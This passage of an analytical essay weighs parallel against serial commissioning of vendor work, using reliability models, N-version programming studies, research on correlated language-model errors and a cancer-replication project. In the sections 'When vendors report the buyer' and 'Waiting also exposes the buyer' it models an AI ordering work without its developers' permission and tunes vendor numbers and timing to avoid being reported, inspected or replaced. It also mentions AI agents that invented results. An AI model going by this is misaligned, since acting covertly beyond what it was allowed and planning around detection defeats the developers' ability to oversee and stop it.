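If the AI's written instructions leave out the drying time, many shops will guess, and they may guess alike because they learned the same trade habits. But an experienced sprayer may notice the gap and ask, so a fault in the instructions is less likely than a design fault to ruin every attempt.

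Vendors that have never heard of each other can still fail together if they share a supplier or material. A bad batch of primer spoils the work of every shop that bought it, though shops that bought elsewhere are unaffected. Contamination at one American vaccine plant similarly spoiled doses on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The test can also be wrong for every vendor. If the salt bath is far harsher than garden conditions, it will reject coatings that would have lasted for years. If it is too gentle, it will pass a bad coating, which may be worse because the buyer then stops looking for a better one.

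The 60% risk in the example could consist of a 45% chance of a wrong design belief and a 10% chance of a ruinous fault at each of the other three layers, since 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 40%. If the buyer removed the supplier risk entirely by having the shops use different primers, the ceiling would rise only from 40% to about 45%. The reply's second premise, that one shop's faulty oven doesn't affect another shop's samples, is true but doesn't apply to any of these layers.

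#### The beta factor

Engineers seldom know enough to list every shared cause, so they often use a single number instead. In the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, β is the share of an item's failures that come from a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen give a formula for two identical sensors, either of which can raise the alarm. If each has a small chance *x* of failing unnoticed between inspections, the average chance that both are out of action when needed is about

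((1 − β)x)²/3 + βx/2.

If *x* is 1%, one sensor alone would be out of action one time in 200, and two fully independent sensors would both be out about one time in 30,000. If β is 10%, both would be out one time in 1,900, nearly always because of the common cause.

In the pump example, an attempt fails 90% of the time, and 60 of those 90 percentage points come from the shared causes, so β is 67%. In the table, each attempt's chance of success stays at 10% and only β changes.

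| β | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 40% | 82% | 91% |
| 33% | 38% | 67% | 70% |
| 67% | 31% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

Parallel commissioning works nearly as well as its defenders hope if β is 10%, but if β is 90%, the buyer should stop at about three vendors and work on a better idea instead. With only five attempts, β makes fairly little difference until it is very high.

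Safety engineers usually work with low values of β. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys published in 1987, runs from 0.1% for the best ratings to 30% for the worst. But these values describe mature products that mostly work, and engineers have already removed many of their design faults. A new coating or machine usually doesn't work, and a wrong idea is one of the most likely reasons. So β is probably higher than 10% for the first attempts at something new, though it might well be that low for the hundredth order of a proven coating, when most failures come from individual shops.

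Even for sensors, the estimates are rough. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary and unexplained. The model also assumes that a common cause disables every item, which is too pessimistic for a bad batch of primer that reaches eight shops out of twenty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are similar in ways such as manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and warns that uncertainty in this kind of modelling can lead analysts to overestimate shared failures. A buyer could likewise treat its vendors as several groups, each with its own supplier, although all the groups would still share the AI's design.

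### Paying for attempts that differ

The buyer can improve its odds by making the attempts less alike. Suppose it gives ten of the twenty shops recipes that rest on a second, unrelated belief about rust, with the same 55% chance of being right as the first. Its chance of success then rises from 40% to 56%. Even if the second belief has only a 30% chance of being right, the split raises the chance of success to 48%.

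These figures assume that errors in the two beliefs are independent, which is optimistic when one AI formed both. People who work separately can also make the same errors, as Knight and Leveson found when they had many programmers each write the same program.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled how different a sponsor's research projects should be. In their model, two teams work on the same problem, and only the better result has any value. Each team picks a project from a line. Projects close together on the line tend to succeed or fail together, and projects far from the middle cost more because they are more unusual. If all projects cost the same, the sponsor would send the teams to opposite ends. With the extra cost of unusual projects, the best pair usually lies somewhere between the middle and the ends.

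In one version of the model, every project costs the same but unusual ones are less likely to work. If each project has a chance *p* of success and the correlation between the two is 1 − *d*, the chance of at least one success is (1 + d)p − dp². Suppose that *p* is 40% when both teams use the standard approach and falls as 0.4 − 0.2d² when they move apart (these numbers are invented). The results are:

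| Correlation | Chance for each project | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% |
| 0 | 20% | 36% |

The buyer does best by accepting somewhat worse projects that fail on different occasions. But it would do worse with two completely unrelated projects that are each unlikely to succeed than with two copies of the standard approach.

Dasgupta and Maskin, who were mainly interested in competition, found that rival firms choose projects that are too similar. A firm that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that one of them succeeds where the other fails. Society benefits from that, but the firm gets nothing when its rival succeeds. An AI that orders all the attempts benefits whichever vendor succeeds, so its position is closer to that of the planner in the model. Scherer's warning that a single organisation may favour certain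 approaches still applies, because the planner in the model knows how correlated the projects are and the AI may not.

Because only the best result counts, a buyer with many vendors can also take more risks on quality. Dasgupta and Maskin compare a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5 with one that ranges from 3 to 6. Both average 4.5. If the results are the years a coating lasts and the buyer orders two independent attempts, the better one lasts an average of 4.67 years for the safe project and 5 years for the risky one.

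They also mention a case where dependence between projects helps. In basic research, sometimes only one approach is right and nobody knows which, so the failure of one makes the others more likely to succeed. Loch and colleagues modelled this situation.

### When vendors report the buyer

Suppose that the AI is ordering coatings without its developers' permission, and that each vendor has a chance *q* of reporting the order to somebody who then ends the whole effort. With independent attempts, the chance of success is

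(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first part rises with every vendor but soon levels off, while the second keeps shrinking. So there is a best number of vendors, and adding more beyond it hurts more than it helps. The table keeps *p* at 10% and compares independent attempts with attempts that have the 60% risk of failing together.

| Chance that each vendor reports | Best number, independent | Chance of success | Best number, shared risk | Chance of success |
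|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44 | 95% | 20 | 39% |
| 1% | 23 | 72% | 12 | 34% |
| 5% | 11 | 39% | 7 | 24% |
| 10% | 7 | 25% | 5 | 18% |

When *q* rises from 1% to 5%, the best chance the buyer can get from independent attempts falls from about 72% to 39%. Shared failures make this worse, because each extra vendor then adds less to the chance of success but just as much exposure.

No one knows what *q* would be in practice. A paint shop has little reason to report an order for a garden pump, while vendors in some other trades have rules for checking customers and orders. The effect of a report matters as much as its probability. With *q* at 5%, twenty independent attempts still have an 86% chance of success if a report stops only the order it concerns, but 31% if any report ends the whole effort. So a vendor that cancels a suspicious order without telling anyone provides very little protection.

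Vendors could also compare notes. Suppose *q* is 1% and each pair of vendors has an additional 0.5% chance of noticing something together that neither would notice alone. The buyer's best number of vendors then falls from 23 to ten, and its best chance of success falls from 72% to 47%. Doubling the number of vendors roughly quadruples the number of pairs (twenty vendors make 190), so shared records hurt a buyer with many vendors more than one with few.

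Suspicion can be correlated too, because the similarities that make vendors' attempts fail together also make them overlook the same things. This helps the buyer. If each of twenty vendors has an independent 5% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reports is 36%. But if the orders look odd to every vendor half the time and ordinary the other half, the vendors' chances of reporting rise and fall together. If each vendor has a 10% chance of reporting when the orders look odd and no chance when they look ordinary, the average is still 5%, but the chance that nobody reports is 56%.

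#### Waiting also exposes the buyer

In the model, a buyer who orders one coating at a time is more likely to succeed before anyone reports it than a buyer who places many orders at once, because it stops ordering after the first success. If *q* is 1%, the one-at-a-time buyer succeeds before being reported 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the best single round of parallel orders. If *q* is 5%, the figures are 66% and 39%. Ordering one at a time may also involve many vendors, and it takes much longer, with an average of about nine rounds when *q* is 1% and seven when it is 5%.

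The answer becomes stronger if delay adds its own risk, because the developers might inspect the AI's activity or replace it whatever the vendors do. Suppose the chance of that is 3% per round and *q* is 1%. Ordering one coating at a time then succeeds 71% of the time, and ordering them all in a single round succeeds at most 70% of the time. Ordering batches of six until a coating works succeeds 83% of the time and takes fewer than two rounds on average. A few rounds of moderate size therefore do better than either extreme, as in the models of search.

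### How long people keep secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how quickly secrets leak. He wanted to show that the moon landings, for example, could not be a hoax, because too many people would have had to keep quiet. If *N* people know a secret and each has a chance *p* of giving it away in a year, the chance of a leak within *t* years is

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)).

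Here, exp is the exponential function, and *p* no longer means the chance that an attempt works. Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals, assuming that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | about 4 in a million |
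| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | about 4 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | about 245 in a million |

Using the lowest rate, he calculated that a group must have no more than about 2,500 members to keep the risk of a leak below 5% for five years, or about 1,250 for ten.

Taken at face value, Grimes's rates suggest a low risk of leaks even for a buyer with many vendors. If five people at each of sixty workshops see the order, 300 people could leak it. Over a year, the chance of a leak would be about 0.1% at the lowest rate and 7% at the highest. Over a single three-week round it would be far smaller, which would put *q* well below the 1% in the table above.

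But Grimes counts only people who know the secret, and he leaves out the chance that an outsider uncovers it. The sprayers don't know the AI's purpose, so they can't leak it. They also have no loyalty to the buyer, and may mention a strange order to a colleague without thinking of it as a secret. The rate of such remarks could be much higher or lower than a spy agency's rate of leaks.

Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small group that never needs to add members. An AI that confides in no human is an extreme case. It could be exposed only by people who notice something odd, and Grimes's model doesn't cover them.

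#### Criticism of the leak model

Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes's rates are unreliable because he looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true rate might be lower. Hagen also objects that the three cases have little in common. Doctors published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal the surveillance.

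Another of Hagen's objections points the other way. Grimes counted the entire staff of each organisation, although probably only some of them knew. If 300 of the agency's 30,000 employees knew about the surveillance, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes chose the larger count to be generous to the conspirators, but he then applied the resulting low rate to whole organisations, including all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. Hagen thinks a few hundred of them might have been in a position to expose a faked landing.

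The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites, points out that none of the three people who revealed these scandals was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst had taken no part in the fraud he exposed at the FBI laboratory, and Peter Buxtun was a worried employee of the health service. Hagen replies that they were at least insiders, and so more likely than strangers to find out. The fact that innocent insiders revealed the scandals is a problem for Grimes's formula, but it makes his cases more relevant to vendors, whose staff would also be innocent and close enough to notice something.

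The cases also show that a report may have no effect for years. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors, who ignored them. Exposure requires somebody to act, so *q* in the vendor model must combine the chance that a vendor reports with the chance that the report has an effect. A buyer also may not need to keep its secret for long. Hagen repeats the philosopher David Coady's argument that a conspiracy can succeed if it stays hidden only until it reaches its goal.

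The mathematics also had mistakes. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, showed that the formula fails when the size of the group changes. Some of Grimes's curves had the chance of a leak falling over time, which is impossible because a leak cannot be undone. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) accepted the point and replaced the formula, but noted that his main results assumed a group of constant size and still stood. Another commenter objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when the rate in one was more than fifty times the rate in the others.

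For large groups, the formula's result also depends on the unit of time, because the formula allows at most one expected leak per unit, however many people know. In 2016 Grimes worked in years, and the chance of a leak among 714,000 drug company employees reached 95% after 3.17 years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, worked in weeks with nearly the same rate per person, and the chance among about 887,000 employees reached 95% after only 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from the change of units. The effect is negligible for a few hundred people.

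#### Person-weeks

When the leak rate is low and the group is small, the risk in the corrected model is nearly proportional to the number of people who know multiplied by how long they have known. This relationship is useful for comparing parallel and serial orders even if Grimes's rates are wrong.

If each of the pump's sixty recipes has a 5% chance of working and every shop has five people, ordering all sixty at once involves 300 people for three weeks, or 900 person-weeks of exposure. Ordering one at a time and stopping at the first success involves fewer shops on average, but people in the early shops can still talk while the later ones work. Exposure therefore averages about 4,900 person-weeks, more than five times as much.

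In this calculation the buyer is safer ordering everything at once, while in the earlier model it was safer ordering one coating at a time. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about when people report. If a vendor either objects on reading the order or never does, the risk depends on the number of orders, and it helps the buyer to go slowly. If people remember the job and may mention it months later, the risk grows with time, so the buyer does better to finish quickly. Both assumptions are plausible, and it isn't clear which matters more.

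### Money, coordination and practice

Besides paying $2,000 for each attempt, the buyer has to agree terms with every vendor and answer questions. An AI can do most of this faster than a human purchasing department, and can answer fifty shops at the same time. But it can't reduce the hours a shop manager spends reading the contract, and some questions, such as whether the part is meant to look so dull, are hard to answer without seeing the sample.

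Suppose that this work adds $500 for each vendor, and that every separate design belief adds $10,000, because it needs different materials, its own instructions and changes to the test. With twenty vendors, and the same 10% chance of a ruinous fault in the instructions, the materials and the test, the buyer's choices are:

| Separate beliefs | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $60,000 |
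| 2 | 56% | $70,000 |
| 4 | 65% | $90,000 |
| 20 | 69% | $250,000 |

The second belief raises the chance by 16 percentage points and costs $10,000. Going from four beliefs to twenty raises it by about five points and costs $160,000. No number of beliefs could raise the chance above 73%, because the other three layers remain. Hiring twenty more vendors to work on the original belief would cost $50,000 and barely raise the chance.

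Using different designs can also cause mistakes. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different kinds of equipment side by side because it adds complexity and staff may make maintenance errors. A buyer with four designs could likewise send the wrong primer to a shop, or compare results from tests that measured different things.

Splitting the work also gives each shop less practice. Suppose that each time a shop doubles the number of pumps it has coated, the cost of the next one falls by 20%. If one shop coats all twenty pumps, the last costs 38% as much as the first, and the job costs about $21,000. Four shops coating five pumps each would charge about $30,000 in total, and twenty shops coating one each would charge $40,000.

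Splitting the work among many vendors may harm quality more than price. Suppose the 25% chance of success when the design belief is right is the product of a 50% chance that the recipe's details are right and a 50% chance that a new shop applies it properly. If a practised shop applies it properly 90% of the time, its attempts succeed 45% of the time, and five of them are worth about as much as ten from newcomers. Circulating the reports wouldn't solve this, because they don't convey tacit knowledge. The buyer could pay the sprayers to visit each other, but they would then pick up each other's bad habits and could discuss the customer. Dasgupta and Maskin similarly say that a sponsor should back a single project if the savings from scale outweigh the benefits of variety.

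Practice also takes time. A shop that coats twenty pumps one after another learns from each, but the buyer waits through most of the rounds of work it hoped to avoid.

Using several designs can still help when any vendor might expose the effort. If each of the twenty vendors has a 1% chance of ending it, one design based on one belief gives a 33% chance of success, and four designs based on different beliefs give 53%. Four designs would probably involve more questions and more unusual materials, giving people more reason to be suspicious. But the chance that each vendor reports would have to rise from 1% to more than 3% with four designs before the buyer did better with one.

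## Experiments on whether separate attempts fail separately

Whether twenty vendors are much better than three depends largely on β, the share of failures that come from a common cause. Software engineers are well placed to study shared failures because they can have many people write the same program and run every version on the same inputs. More recently, researchers have studied how often language models make the same mistakes, which matters here because one AI would write all the buyer's designs and instructions.

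### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a voting program accepts the majority output. Its advocates assumed the versions would fail independently. Engineers were already using the method in the 1980s. The Airbus A310, for example, had two programs controlling its flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much.

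*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to read simulated radar reflections and determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other.

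Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that they had checked thoroughly. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

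The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times if they had failed independently, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The gap is wider for larger groups. If failures were independent, three or more programs would fail together about once in two million inputs, but this happened 704 times in one million. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

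Voting still helped. Groups of three programs had an average failure rate of 0.004%, about 17 times lower than that of single programs. If the failures had been independent, the groups' rate would have been around 0.0001%, more than 600 times lower than the single-program rate.

A buyer of physical work, by contrast, needs only one success. On each of the million inputs, at least 19 of the 27 programs gave the right answer, so somebody who could recognise a right answer would always have found one. The experiment still shows that people working separately make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. But the programs had already passed an acceptance test and almost always worked, so the experiment can't show how often 27 first attempts at something new would all fail.

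### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and roughly half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of their possible orders. Unrelated faults could also make programs fail on the same input, because the same awkward arrangement of points could cause errors in different calculations.

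The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a teacher doesn't explain them. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems also made several of the same mistakes as others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that shows why this matters. Let *h* be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Some inputs are harder than others, so *h* varies. If *m* is the average of *h* over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is

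m² + the variance of *h*.

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input would be only m², where m is the average chance that one program fails. The chance that both fail equals m² only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often, even if the programmers never meet and have nothing in common.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

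Extra attempts still help in this example, because each new program cuts the chance that all of them fail by a factor of ten, though the factor would be 1,000 if failures were independent. This shared failure is therefore milder than the wrong belief about rust in the earlier pump example, which ruined every attempt however many the buyer ordered. But if an input is so hard that nobody gets it right, extra programs don't help.

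Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods. If each method does badly on inputs that the other handles easily, two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is another reason for the buyer to pay for designs with different weaknesses.

#### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, had imposed no proper development method, and had tested the programs too little. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed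 before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no sign that their critics had tested independence. They also noted that their programs were more reliable than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs.

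The strongest evidence on their side came from a larger experiment that NASA led. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended. The researchers, who included one of Avizienis's former students, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that they did not fail independently.

The critics may still be right that a better process would reduce shared faults. Knight and Leveson said that nobody had yet shown this in a controlled experiment. They added that in one study even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. But they had rejected the assumption that programs fail independently for only one problem, and they thought N-version programming might still be worthwhile with more versions.

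### The same test with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct programs (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. As before, they ran the programs that passed on a million inputs.

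This time 27 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The count was 419 within each of the three languages, which suggests that mostly the same inputs caused failures in all three.

Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the second circle can be far larger than the first. Agents took this plausible shortcut in different languages and with models from different companies.

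Changing the agent helped only a little. Ron and colleagues compared all the pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written by the same agent system and 55% of pairs written by different systems. The exception was OpenAI's Codex, whose 11 accepted programs never failed. A buyer who needed one perfect program would therefore have gained a lot by including Codex, and very little by ordering more programs from agents that shared the mistake.

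Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is still useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting did much less to correct the mistake many of them shared.

The shared specification may also be to blame. Ron and colleagues traced some of the smaller faults to an ambiguity in how it described angles. According to Shape of Code, people often suggest the specification as a cause of shared mistakes, but there is no known published study that tests the idea. An AI's instructions to workshops would also be a shared specification.

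### When language models are wrong together

Programs that can be checked with geometry are an unusual case. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most of the right answers.

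In one set of results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match a third of the time. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

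When two models both got a question wrong, they agreed on the answer more often if they came from the same developer, by about two percentage points in the smaller set of models and seven in the larger. Sharing a basic architecture added about eight points in the larger set. In the smaller set, agreement was also about 13 points higher between two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

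Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more similar. They use a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if each were right on a random set of questions and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options, they would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A CAPA of zero means they agree no more than chance predicts, and one means they always agree. When a model gives a probability for each option, CAPA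 uses those probabilities instead of only the top choice.

It isn't clear why better models would make more similar mistakes. They may learn from much the same text. Difficulty may also play a part, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Once models answer all the easy questions correctly, their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option, or perhaps a mistake in the answer key. In either case, a more capable AI will probably make fewer mistakes, but another capable AI is more likely to make the same ones.

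This also limits how well one AI can check another's designs before the buyer pays for them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge accepted 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% from a more accurate model in another family. If two models make the same mistake about rust, one may well approve the other's faulty recipe.

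Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market that resembles a buyer with many vendors. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ of them, about 0.3%, would get no interview. With language models, the figure was about 20%. Between five and six firms ranking at random would leave out the same share, so by this measure the twenty firms amounted to fewer than six independent attempts. Some of this agreement was correct, because a weak applicant should do badly everywhere. But agreement would harm a buyer if every model it consulted gave a low rating to a design that would have worked.

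### Whether different prompts or models restore variety

Multiple-choice questions limit how different two answers can be. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used open-ended requests instead, such as asking for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how similar pairs of answers were on a scale where texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

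When a single model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Metaphors for time from 25 models seemed to fall into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real variety if the models had similar training.

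Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these results overstate the problem. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

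Schaeffer and colleagues also checked which ideas the answers contained. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80% used the river metaphor and 14% used the weaver. There were many other ideas, but each was rare, and many came from a few models that offered several metaphors at once. Among answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85% used the river. The critique therefore weakens the claim that the models have only two ideas, but it gives a buyer who asks 15 models for a design little reason to expect 15 different ones.

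People have long compared time to a river too. Nobody knows whether they would do better, because neither research group has a reliable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Asking for variety helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, including one that told the model to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then pick another. Every wording made the answers more varied in meaning. With the best ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, and many more answers were too vague or mixed to classify. A buyer who asked for an unusual coating this way might get more unusual descriptions but not many more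 ways to stop rust.

Trammell agrees that the lack of variety severely limits today's models. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human teams, because developers can change a neural network much more freely than anyone can change a brain. They could train copies of a model on different material, or let each copy learn from different experience.

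This is plausible, but it's a prediction about what developers could do, and a misaligned AI acting without their help might not be able to retrain itself. It could still consult models from several companies. Results from Kim and colleagues and Ron and colleagues suggest that this would add some variety, but much less than you might expect from the number of models.

### Parallel and serial work compared directly

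Shared mistakes matter less if working in parallel has other advantages. In a 2010 experiment, Steven Dow and colleagues asked novice designers to make web advertisements. Some got a critique after each prototype, while others made several prototypes in parallel before getting any feedback. Both groups made the same number of prototypes, but the parallel group's final advertisements attracted more clicks and got better ratings from experts. Independent raters also found the parallel group's prototypes more varied.

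The likely reason is that a designer who gets a critique of one idea tends to polish it, while one who has already made three can compare them. The result supports ordering in batches even when the buyer has only a fixed number of attempts. But the parallel group still got feedback and made further prototypes, so the experiment compared a few larger rounds with many small ones and doesn't support ordering everything in a single round. An advertisement also costs little to make, and almost any version works to some degree, whereas a coating either prevents rust or doesn't.

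Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, tested a closer equivalent of the AI buyer's choice. They built "laboratories" out of AI agents that read papers, ran computer experiments and wrote up the results. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt a small language model to solve 500 mathematics problems. In one test, a single laboratory worked alone and wrote 40 papers. In another, three laboratories wrote 40 papers each and could read one another's papers as soon as they were finished.

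| | One laboratory | Three in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Papers before reaching 76.2% accuracy | 23 | 7 |
| Best accuracy after all papers | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Total cost | $92.0 | $279.6 |

The parallel laboratories reached the milestone in about a third as many steps as the single laboratory. If the count of seven refers to each laboratory, the three wrote about 21 papers together, nearly the same as the single laboratory's 23, so up to that point they had saved time without wasting much work. Later, they wrote three times as many papers for a small improvement in the final score, and sometimes tested the same idea twice.

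That final improvement of 1.6 percentage points may not be real, because it amounts to eight problems out of 500, and the best of 120 papers would probably beat the best of 40 by luck alone. Three more laboratories working alone averaged 77.4%, while the three parallel ones averaged 78.7%. The agents also sometimes invented results, so people had to check the code and output by hand before trusting a score.

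Schmidgall and Moor also ran one laboratory that could not read its own earlier papers. After about ten papers, thirty more attempts added almost nothing. It never got above 73.8%, while the laboratory that could read its earlier papers reached 78.2%. This was a single run, but it comes closest to showing what happens when attempts can't learn from each other, as in a single round of orders. The parallel laboratories did well because they shared results, which an AI could do between vendors only after the samples came back.

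The experiment used at most three laboratories, and each paper took little more than an hour. It can't show whether thirty laboratories would be faster still. Trammell's proposed test with growing groups of agents would measure that.

### From programs to workshops

Running the programs in these experiments involved no manual work. A computer runs the same program the same way every time, so the failures came from the design or from how the author understood the specification. For the buyer of pump coatings, the experiments are therefore evidence about the work that one AI does for every vendor, not about the manual work each vendor does. If separate students and separate companies' models often make the same mistake, twenty recipes from one AI are likely to share more mistakes.

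Workshops add their own failures, such as faulty ovens and careless spraying. These are probably more independent than the AI's, but Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to manual work as well as to programs, because many shops will badly clean a weld that is awkward to clean.

Suppose a recipe is sound and each shop has a 50% chance of applying it properly. If five shops succeed or fail independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets it right. Now suppose the job is equally likely to be easy, so that each shop has a 90% chance, or hard, so that each has a 10% chance. Each shop's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds falls to about 70%.

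Ordering the same recipe from several shops helps distinguish bad recipes from bad workmanship, but not completely. A recipe that fails everywhere may be wrong, or it may be good but hard to carry out by hand. In the example, a good recipe that is hard to carry out would fail in all five shops 59% of the time.

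## Studies of laboratory work ordered from outside vendors

From 2013 to 2020, the organisers of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology bought laboratory work in much the way an AI without a body would have to. They aimed to repeat experiments from well-known papers to see whether the results were the same. The organisers came from the Center for Open Science in the United States and from Science Exchange, an online marketplace for laboratory services. They wrote the instructions, collected quotes, paid vendors to do the experiments and studied the data. Of the 48 vendors, 22 were shared facilities at universities and 26 were contract research organisations, companies that do laboratory work for outside clients.

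In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington, Denis and colleagues report that they planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. In one respect this should have been easier than making something new, because each experiment had already been reported to work. But outside experts had to approve every plan in advance, and the vendors had to stay close to the original method, whereas a buyer who only wants a working pump coating can change whatever it likes.

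### Where the experiments were lost

| Stage | Experiments left |
|---|---|
| Chosen from the papers | 193 |
| Still going after letters to the original authors | 110 |
| Written up as a plan and sent to reviewers | 97 |
| Plan accepted | 87 |
| Started in a laboratory | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The project did not complete 143 experiments, and no laboratory had started work on 117 of them. Extra vendors would not have helped with most of the 117, because the organisers couldn't complete the instructions, couldn't get the materials, or expected the work to cost too much. The organisers also gave up some experiments that looked feasible to finish others, and more money might have saved the ones they gave up.

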